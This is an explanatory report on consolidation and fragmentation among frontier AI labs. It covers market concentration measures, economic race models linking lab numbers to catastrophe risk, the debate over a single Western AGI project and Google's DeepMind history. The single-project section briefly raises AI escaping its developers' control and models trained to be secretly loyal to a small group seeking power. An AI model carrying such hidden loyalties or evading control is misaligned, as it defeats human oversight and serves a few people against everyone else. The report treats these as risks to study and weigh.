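# Mergers, splits and new foundings among frontier AI labs, and their effects on competition and safety

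## How AI labs merge, split and form

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, and only a handful exist. Since 2014 these labs have bought start-ups, merged with other companies, reorganised their own research groups and lost staff who founded competitors. These changes affect who competes with whom in a fast-growing market, and who decides how to test a very capable model and when to release it. The people behind the changes have often given safety as a reason.

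In December 2026 the leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI research group is Google DeepMind. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Within about two weeks, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026), and Anthropic regained it with a new model that scores 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

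### The forms of change

A consolidation reduces the number of independent decision-makers over frontier research, and a fragmentation increases it. Labs have consolidated and fragmented in several ways.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | One company buys another and controls it from then on | Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 |
| Internal merger | Two research groups of the same company become one | Google joined DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, in 2023 |
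| Merger of companies | Two companies combine under common ownership | Elon Musk's AI company xAI combined with the social network X in 2025 |
| Hire-and-license deal | A company hires most of a start-up's key staff and pays to license its technology, without buying the start-up | Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024 |
| Split by departing staff | A group leaves a lab together and founds a competitor | Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 |
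| New founding | Founders start a lab without breaking away from any single one | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in 2015 |

Mergers, splits and new foundings overlap. An acquisition paid for in the buyer's shares can look much like a merger, and most people who found a new lab have worked at another one. Legal form is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. DeepMind kept its own leadership and research agenda for years after Google bought it, so one could date that consolidation to 2014, when the owner changed, or to 2023, when DeepMind and Google Brain came under one leader.

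### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities in many countries can review a merger and block or change it, a power known as merger control. To judge whether a merger would leave too few firms in a market, they commonly start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares.

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm here, with four times the share of the smallest, contributes sixteen times as much to the total. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a market with a single firm.

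If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because the sum loses a² and b² and gains (a + b)². Here the increase is 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Five firms of equal size give an HHI of 2,000, and six give 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. They would presume this of the merger in the example because it easily exceeds both HHI thresholds, even though the new firm's share is exactly 30 percent and so does not exceed the share threshold.

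These thresholds are strict for an already concentrated market. In the four-firm example, the leader would trigger the presumption by buying any rival with more than 1.25 percent of sales. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence, and they need more of it the further the merger exceeds the thresholds.

From 1982 to 2010 the agencies used thresholds of 1,800 and 100. They then relaxed them to 2,500 and 200, as the National Law Review notes, and returned to the older figures in the 2023 guidelines. Those guidelines remained in use after the change of administration. Ferguson, as chairman of the FTC, told staff in February 2025 that the agency would keep using them until it adopted a revision, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated them as current in October 2026.

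### What the index leaves out

The HHI misses much of what happens among AI labs because it measures sales, while many of the changes involve people and research groups. The clearest case is an internal merger. Google's market share was the same before and after it combined Google Brain and DeepMind, so the index did not change. Merger control would not normally apply either, because the guidelines describe a typical merger as one that brings two market participants under common control, and the two groups had already been under common control for nine years.

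A hire-and-license deal also leaves the index unchanged on the day it happens. The start-up still exists and its customers still buy from it, even if most of the people who built the product now work elsewhere. If the start-up declines, the index may change a year later, long after the deal is done.

Such a deal can also avoid the notice that companies must give US authorities before a large transaction. National Law Review's *FTC Announces New HSR Notification Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the current minimum as $133.9 million. The rule covers voting securities, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses. Hiring is not on that list, though a licence can count as an asset, depending on its terms.

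By the 2ab formula, buying a lab that sells nothing yet adds zero points to measured concentration, however good its researchers are. DeepMind, for example, had almost no sales in 2014. Measured concentration also stays the same at first when a group leaves a lab to found another, because the new lab has no customers and the old one keeps all of its own.

A plain HHI calculation also ignores part-ownership. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner. Amazon also sells its own AI models, and the calculation would treat the two companies as unrelated competitors. The US guidelines address this in a separate guideline on minority stakes that give an investor influence without control.

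The 2023 merger guidelines also make harm to the labour market a separate ground for challenging a merger, according to JD Supra. An authority could in principle calculate an HHI for the employers of frontier researchers instead of the sellers of models. This measure would immediately reflect a mass hiring, but not the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, because their staff already had the same employer.

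### How many labs there are

Good data on market shares is scarce, even for ordinary sales. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, says that data on shares "is difficult to obtain".

The best public substitute comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked how much text each lab's models processed there. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent in early 2025. That share alone would have added 2,500 points to an HHI, enough to make the market highly concentrated whatever shares the other labs held. By the middle of the year Google had overtaken Anthropic with just over 40 percent, and in late August xAI took a large share from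 both.

On almost any day, the shares would have shown a concentrated market, but over the year the leader repeatedly lost its place. The paper rightly warns against reading these shares as those of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups, nearly half of recent use was programming, and the figures leave out everyone who talks to a chatbot directly.

Where market shares are hard to measure, the US guidelines allow the cruder method of counting significant competitors. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

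Most of those developers are far from the frontier. Demirer and colleagues, who counted differently, found 85 model creators by December 2025, 75 of which made open models, which anyone can download and run. The other 10 made closed models, available only on the creator's terms, and that number had not grown since April. The top-ranked models are closed. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI" at the leading edge.

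The OECD has an intermediate measure called the AI Economic Frontier, made up of the models that offer the best performance available at their price. A cheap model can be on this frontier even if it is far less capable than the best models. The number of developers with a place on it rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a place typically lasts only a few months. The lead in raw capability also changes more often than it used to. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year, but from about April 2024 the lead changed hands much more often.

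Despite the mergers, splits and new labs, the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large firms dominate it. Entry is expensive, and a few companies control the inputs a lab needs. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for specialised AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market. OECD Ecoscope's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025) had already listed talent, data and computing power among the inputs whose concentration threatens competition in the long run.

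Economists and lawyers disagree about where this leads. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find that the leading labs now compete fiercely, but that economies of scale may push the market towards fewer firms. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question costs little, so the lab with the most customers can spread the training cost most thinly.

Goldstein and Salib reply that spending a fortune gives a lab only a short lead. Matching the leader six months later costs a fraction of what the leader spent, and the followers often give their models away. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large customer base gives a lab data that improves its models and so attracts more customers. Labs now improve their models mostly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, and for that, well-built practice environments matter more than records of what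 users typed.

Much depends on whether the followers keep up. The gap between the best model overall and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12 in the October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, which counts against Goldstein and Salib's argument. Some of the increase may come from changes to the index, since 60 percent of the new version rests on private questions or held-out answers, which labs cannot easily train their models to pass. But earlier tests may have made the followers look closer than they were. The OECD also lists AI models that help to improve themselves among the feedback loops that could make an early lead last.

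The right count depends on the question. A company that wants cheap translation has dozens of suppliers, and a merger between two of them would hardly matter to it. But only three or four labs are likely to be the first to build a model with some dangerous ability and decide what to do next, so a merger between two of them would remove a quarter or a third of the independent decision-makers. The labs that follow them also matter to this question, but later.

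### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

The cases differ too much for a single verdict, so it helps to look at how competition, talent concentration, information sharing and safety practice changed after each one.

A market is competitive when buyers can choose among several good suppliers and newcomers can still reach the top. Price is a misleading measure of how a merger affects competition in this industry, although antitrust cases often depend on whether prices rose afterward. The OECD's index of language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so lower prices followed almost any deal in those years, whether or not the deal caused them. Comparing the merged company's prices with its rivals' in the same months would be useful. It is often more informative to check whether a model line disappeared after a deal, whether customers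 lost access to a supplier, or whether a new lab got a competitive model to market.

Talent concentration is the degree to which the researchers who can build frontier models work for a few employers. The useful figures are how many people moved, what share of the old lab's research staff they made up, and whether they were still at the new employer a year later. News reports tend to name three or four famous scientists, which is weak evidence about a lab with hundreds of researchers. An internal merger moves nobody to another employer, but it can narrow researchers' options, because someone who falls out with one group's management can no longer transfer to the other.

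Information sharing includes what a lab discloses to outsiders, through papers, downloadable models, test results and incident reports, and what teams inside a company tell each other. A merger can improve internal sharing while reducing what outsiders learn, so a claim that two groups now "share more" should specify with whom. Good evidence would be written publication policies from before and after the merger, or a count of the lab's papers compared with counts for labs that did not merge. Without a comparison with other labs, an industry-wide move towards secrecy could be mistaken for the effect of one deal.

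Safety practice is what a lab does to find and reduce dangers from its models. Evidence of it includes successive versions of the lab's safety framework (its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them), published test reports, the access it gives to outside evaluators, and decisions to delay or restrict a release. Founders' statements on launch day are evidence of what they intended, but little evidence of what the lab does.

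A safety measure can also harm competition. Anthropic released its Mythos models only to a select group of companies because of what the models could do in cybersecurity. The OECD cites this decision as an example of how early partnerships with large incumbents can confer "an undue competitive advantage".

Timing is least reliable as evidence of cause when judging changes in safety practice, because labs often reorganise, rivals release new models every few weeks, and staff leave for money, boredom or principle. If half of a safety team resigns in the months after a merger, the merger is a plausible cause. Showing that it was the cause requires more evidence, such as a resignation letter that gives the reason or an internal email disclosed in court.

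## What economic models say about the number of labs

A merger between two leading labs leaves one fewer team that could cause a catastrophe and changes how the remaining labs behave. Economists and other theorists have studied that behaviour with race models, in which moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a prize but makes a disaster more likely for everyone. In most of these models, having fewer labs reduces the risk of disaster. The reason varies from model to model, and the size of the effect depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

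### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

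Teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. This loses it ε/n, because each of the n teams is equally likely to win. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the risks it takes.

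Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

The risk rises down each column, as expected, but also from left to right. When teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. Adding teams tends to shrink this lead, so the leader takes less care.

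Both patterns have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Teams take risks when their own capability is low, but a big field will almost certainly contain a strong team that can win safely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. When enmity and μ are both low, disaster is less likely if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

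Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But their model treats a merger as the disappearance of one team, whereas a real merger also pools the skills of two. Under the formula Δ/e, the effect on safety then depends heavily on which labs merge. If the leader absorbs the second lab, its lead grows and it can take more care, but if the second and third labs combine and almost catch the leader, the leader can take less.

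Changing the prize can reduce the risk of disaster as much as reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended the model with a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the losers value too. With three teams that know each other's capabilities, and again with e = 1 and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is 53 percent without the promise. If each team pledges half of the prize to causes that it values 60 percent as highly as its own success, the probability falls to 38 percent, the same as if enmity fell from 1 to 0.625. Going from three teams to two without the pledge would reduce it only to 42 percent.

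### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

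When the same total amount of money, chips and talent is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when someone achieves it.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it. Firms still race above that number. Dziuda's explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors teach, was that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

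As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for every firm, and the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent. A firm that builds AGI then has an expected loss of 20, since 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But a firm that stays out while others race has an expected loss of 80. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected loss falls to 80 − 0.25 × 60 = 65. So it joins, and so do the others, although all would be better off if nobody raced. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

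Consolidation helps in this model because fewer firms put less of the shared pool into speed. New resources from outside the pool always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. They lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms can then spend on safety as well as speed, and raise it when there are more.

A merger is therefore most likely to help if it leaves the industry below the critical number. If the industry stays above it and a rich buyer gives the lab much more to spend, the extra money counteracts the benefit of having one fewer firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, alongside other measures such as credible commitments and a cautious public project. Nobody knows whether the current number of leading labs, three or four, is above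 or below the critical number, so the model is of limited use for judging any particular merger.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on research into more capable models. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that moves more slowly knows more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous stage.

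The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding it up over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain.

In this model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least

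Nr + κ(N−1)π

where:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by coming a month later.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies the odds against a rival by exp(κ).
- π is the prize's share of everything at stake. If the winner receives a prize Π, and each lab also has a value B that it keeps whoever wins, then π = Π/(Π + NB).

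Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. A lab that arrives a month sooner gains r because the payoff comes earlier, and κ(N−1)π/N because its chance at the prize improves. V is the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all the labs took a month longer. Each lab's research produces one Nth of the hazard, so if one lab slows down alone, the hazard falls by only V/N. The lab waits if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N, which means V must be at least Nr + κ(N−1)π, the racing hurdle.

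Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times a lab's other value, so that Π = 3B. This κ means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For three labs, π is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5, and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. The results for two, three and four labs are:

| Labs | π | Nr | κ(N−1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
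|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab makes no further difference, because four labs already spend 95 percent on research, the most they can spend with 5 percent reserved for safety.

If N is 1, the formula reduces to r, so the hurdle is only 0.25 percent. Labs that stay separate but follow a common rule on research face the same hurdle, because they take the whole hazard into account and one of them wins the prize however fast they go. Research then falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent. Going from four labs to three lowers that probability by 6 points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. In this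 model, most of the benefit of consolidation therefore comes from the final merger. A common rule could achieve the same benefit without that merger, but restraint by one lab alone or audits under the White House accord of September 2026 would achieve far less.

These probabilities depend on two assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. Gan then chose the κ that produces this share. The row for three labs therefore comes from Gan's assumptions, and the model calculates how the risk changes for other numbers of labs.

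If the probability of catastrophe without a common rule is set at 25 percent instead of 75, the three-lab hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule then lowers that probability to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. The fitted κ drops to about 0.01, and the formula gives hurdles of roughly 1.1 percent for two labs and 2.3 percent for four. Labs still race harder when there are more of them, but a merger can remove much less risk.

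If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes three labs spend exactly half of their computing power on research, because discounting and the shared hazard alone push them above half. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's input, but the table is of little use to someone who thinks the risk is small even at full speed.

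The table is also based on the assumption that a fixed total hazard is divided equally among the labs, so each lab contributes half of it when there are two and a quarter when there are four. This helps isolate the effect of competition, but a new lab that trains its own powerful models would presumably add danger. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, extra rivals make each lab slightly more patient, because the prize shrinks relative to everything else at stake. Total risk still rises with each added lab in all of Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because more labs can fail.

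As in Bova and colleagues' extension, weakening the contest can reduce the risk of catastrophe more than removing a competitor. With three labs, halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, slightly below the figure for two labs at full κ. If arriving early brought no advantage, the probability for three labs would be 12 percent.

Sharing research could also end the contest. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Armstrong and colleagues find that information raises the danger, but they mean information about rivals' progress, which gives a lab a reason to hurry when a rival is close behind. Gan considers sharing the research results themselves, which removes a rival's lead. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication comes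 with delays and omissions and also reaches foreign competitors.

None of these models fully describes a real merger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the total pool of resources stays the same when the number of firms falls. In Gan's, each lab has its own computing power, which disappears with the lab. An actual buyer keeps the chips and many of the researchers. Gan assumes that doubling the computing power spent on research raises its pace by only about 41 percent at any given level of capability, so pooling would not double a merged lab's speed, but it would recover some of the speed lost in the table.

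### What rivals contribute

The race models treat rivals mainly as a source of pressure, but a lab may also learn from a rival's experience without taking the same risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a new AI system immediately or test it privately first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, while private testing may miss a fault. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later.

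Competition can lead firms to release too soon or to hold back too much. In a race to the bottom, both firms may release at once even though they would earn more in total by testing first. Alternatively, a firm may wait for its rival to take the risk and learn from the result. If both firms wait, or only one releases, they may learn less than would maximize their joint profit, a problem Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

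An example shows how the race to the bottom arises. Suppose each system is unsafe with probability 0.53, a safe release earns 1, an unsafe one loses 1, and private testing catches every fault. The firms value both periods equally. A firm that releases an untested system loses 0.06 on average in the first period. But if both systems are safe, the firm that released first keeps 70 percent of the market instead of 50, which is worth an extra 0.2.

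If the two systems have exactly the same faults, both are safe with probability 0.47. A firm that goes first then gains 0.094 on average and loses 0.06, so both firms rush. If their faults are unrelated, both are safe with probability 0.22 and the average gain is 0.044, which is less than the loss. A firm would then rush only if it expected its rival to rush too, because two firms that release together split the first-period loss.

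Insufficient entry occurs only when tests are imperfect. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, insufficient entry replaces a race to the bottom as the main problem. In the version that Choi and colleagues analyse most fully, the distortion disappears once that probability exceeds about 0.73, because no firm then wants to release early, with or without a competitor.

This is a limited argument for having more labs. The model always has two firms, so we cannot use it to judge whether a third would help. Choi and colleagues judge whether entry is insufficient by the firms' joint profit. They find that both firms should wait if a catastrophe would do enormous damage to society and later payoffs do not count for much more than present ones. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period of harm, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice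 but much less so for a system that escapes its developers' control.

The result on similar technology is more relevant to mergers and splits. Researchers who leave a lab usually take its methods with them, so a new lab may add a competitor whose AI models are similar to existing ones. In Choi and colleagues' economic model, having more competitors with similar technology makes a race to the bottom more likely.

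Variety also matters after release, because if hospitals, banks and government agencies all build on the same few models, one flaw can disrupt all of them at once. Choi and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, by a panel that 30 governments helped to nominate, lists such single points of failure among the risks of a concentrated market. A merger that retires one of two model lines makes this problem worse, even if the merged lab is more careful than either was before.

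Rivals also give customers a choice, and customers may choose the safer product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this works only if customers prefer safe products and can recognise them. A lab with a poor safety record then loses sales and reputation, and may face lawsuits or stricter regulation.

AI often fails these conditions. Customers cannot inspect a large neural network for hidden dangers, and some of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A central part of Anthropic's strategy is nonetheless a "race to the top", in which safety helps a lab compete and so pushes its rivals to improve. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this pressure works when models are unreliable in ways that upset customers. The pressure seems much weaker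 for dangers that customers never see, which are the ones the race models cover.

Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth so much. A later entrant can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may have no end, so the leader would have to keep defending its position. Goldstein and Salib's point that followers can match a frontier model cheaply within months suggests the same. If they are right, κ is small, and reducing the number of labs would remove less danger than Gan's table implies. AI that speeds up AI research would raise κ if it allowed a small lead to grow.

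### One project or several

The most extreme form of consolidation would put all the leading work into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers this option for the United States and its allies. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

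The main argument for a single project is that Western labs would stop racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project can also compete, and the realistic alternative may be several labs under regulation that limits the race. Separate labs also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

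It is unclear how a single project would affect competition with China. Pooling Western computing power might extend the American lead and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise in response, and a large government-backed project could be slow and bureaucratic. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew very large it could have more buildings and staff to protect than several labs together.

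Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Competing labs have the expertise to notice a rival's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models widely to survive, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and it would work closely with the government. A small group might then use the project to seize lasting control, for example by training models to be secretly loyal to them. Rules could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but it might ignore them once it was powerful. Competing labs cannot stop serving customers as easily, because they need the sales.

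In LessWrong comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, readers raised two objections. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous, so more projects mean more draws. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, three projects would have a 27 percent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 10 percent for a single project. The difference is smaller if the projects use similar methods and would fail in the same way. The other objection was that a single project would probably be much slower, which many people worried about safety would consider an advantage.

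Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent. At that level, reducing the race prevents relatively little harm, and the danger of concentrated power can easily outweigh that benefit. Someone who accepts Gan's 75 percent could agree with them about power and still prefer one project. The race models cannot settle this because their payoffs do not include the harm from one organisation becoming too powerful. Forethought expects the quality of a project's design to matter more than the number of projects.

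### Predictions that the cases can test

The history of AI labs cannot show whether the models' catastrophe probabilities are right. Even a complete takeoff, with or without a catastrophe, would be a single observation, which could hardly distinguish a 53 percent risk from a 75 percent risk. The history also cannot show the effect of going from two leading labs to one, the step that makes the largest difference in Gan's model, because there are still three or four leading labs.

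The cases can be used to test whether labs behave as the race models predict. These models predict that when a strong new lab arrives, the others will spend a larger share of their resources on speed and less time testing their AI systems before release. A merger between competing labs should have the opposite effect. Labs rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so the evidence has to come from things like the size of safety teams and the time between finishing a system and releasing it. A rival that is far behind hardly affects anyone's chance of winning, so the change should come only once the new lab is a serious competitor, which may be years after its founding.

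These predictions depend on the form of consolidation. Google Brain and DeepMind had the same owner before they merged, so they were not competing for separate commercial prizes, and the race models predict little change in the pressure on other labs. Hiring the staff of a start-up far from the frontier should also have little effect. When a lab joins a richer company and stays in the race, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts faster progress. The effect on risk depends on the unknown critical number, so almost any change in safety would be consistent with the model.

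The cases can also help to choose between the race models and the idea of a race to the top. If a lab adopts a costly safety measure and its rivals soon copy it without a law requiring them to, competition is raising safety effort, which Gan's model rules out by holding that effort constant. If rivals speed up and leave their safety measures unchanged, that supports the race models. Release dates may help too, since Choi and colleagues' model suggests that firms learning from each other should wait to see how a rival's system performs, while firms in a race to the bottom should release at nearly the same time.

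Splits are hard to interpret as evidence about competition. When researchers leave a lab over safety and found a competitor, the old lab's safety team shrinks immediately. The race models would also predict less safety effort there, but the departures alone could account for the change, even if competition had no effect. A fairer test would count safety staff at both labs together and check whether their share of the labs' researchers fell once the two began to compete.

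## Google: from two research groups to one

Google consolidated its AI research in stages over twelve years. It bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2021 it ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind from the start, handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-time colleague who works at Google's headquarters in California. Google's main justification for the merger was faster progress. Since the merger, Google has caught up with its rivals, fallen behind and caught up again.

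### The conditions of the purchase

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought the company but did not disclose the price. Press reports cited in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the price between $400 million and $500 million.

As part of the deal, Google reportedly promised DeepMind's leaders that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes (TIME, 2024), and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, 2017). However, Tallinn was not involved in the negotiations, and Google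 did not publish the terms.

The board achieved little. For three years DeepMind refused to say who sat on it or what they discussed. In January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that the board had met, and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. According to TIME, it met only once. DeepMind did better with a second board, which oversaw its work with hospitals. DeepMind named its members, who were unpaid and free to criticise the company in public, but this board had no say over what Google did with DeepMind's research.

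Google soon replaced the first board, a condition DeepMind had negotiated for itself, with the AI Principles of 2018. This was a company-wide policy that Google could change alone. It ruled out building weapons but did not stop Google from selling AI to armed forces for other uses. It also let Google build technology that might cause harm if Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

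### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers also spent years asking Google for more autonomy. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build.

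Google called off the talks in the spring of 2021. Hassabis told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. DeepMind still ran its own research from London, as it had since 2014, but only with Google's permission.

### The merger with Google Brain

Google Brain, based in California, could also claim to be the company's leading AI group. Its researchers and others in neighbouring Google teams had invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, while DeepMind was better known for systems that played Go or predicted the shapes of proteins. When the two groups merged, The Next Web noted that they had become rivals.

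OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that rivalry look like a disadvantage. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. A few months later Hassabis told the writer Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", a remark that a LessWrong *Book review* quotes from Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*.

Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that putting the talent into one team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Hassabis, who became chief executive of the combined unit, gave similar reasons in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), citing greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist and stopped managing large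 teams, according to *Playing catch up in A.I.* (Alba and Love, 2023).

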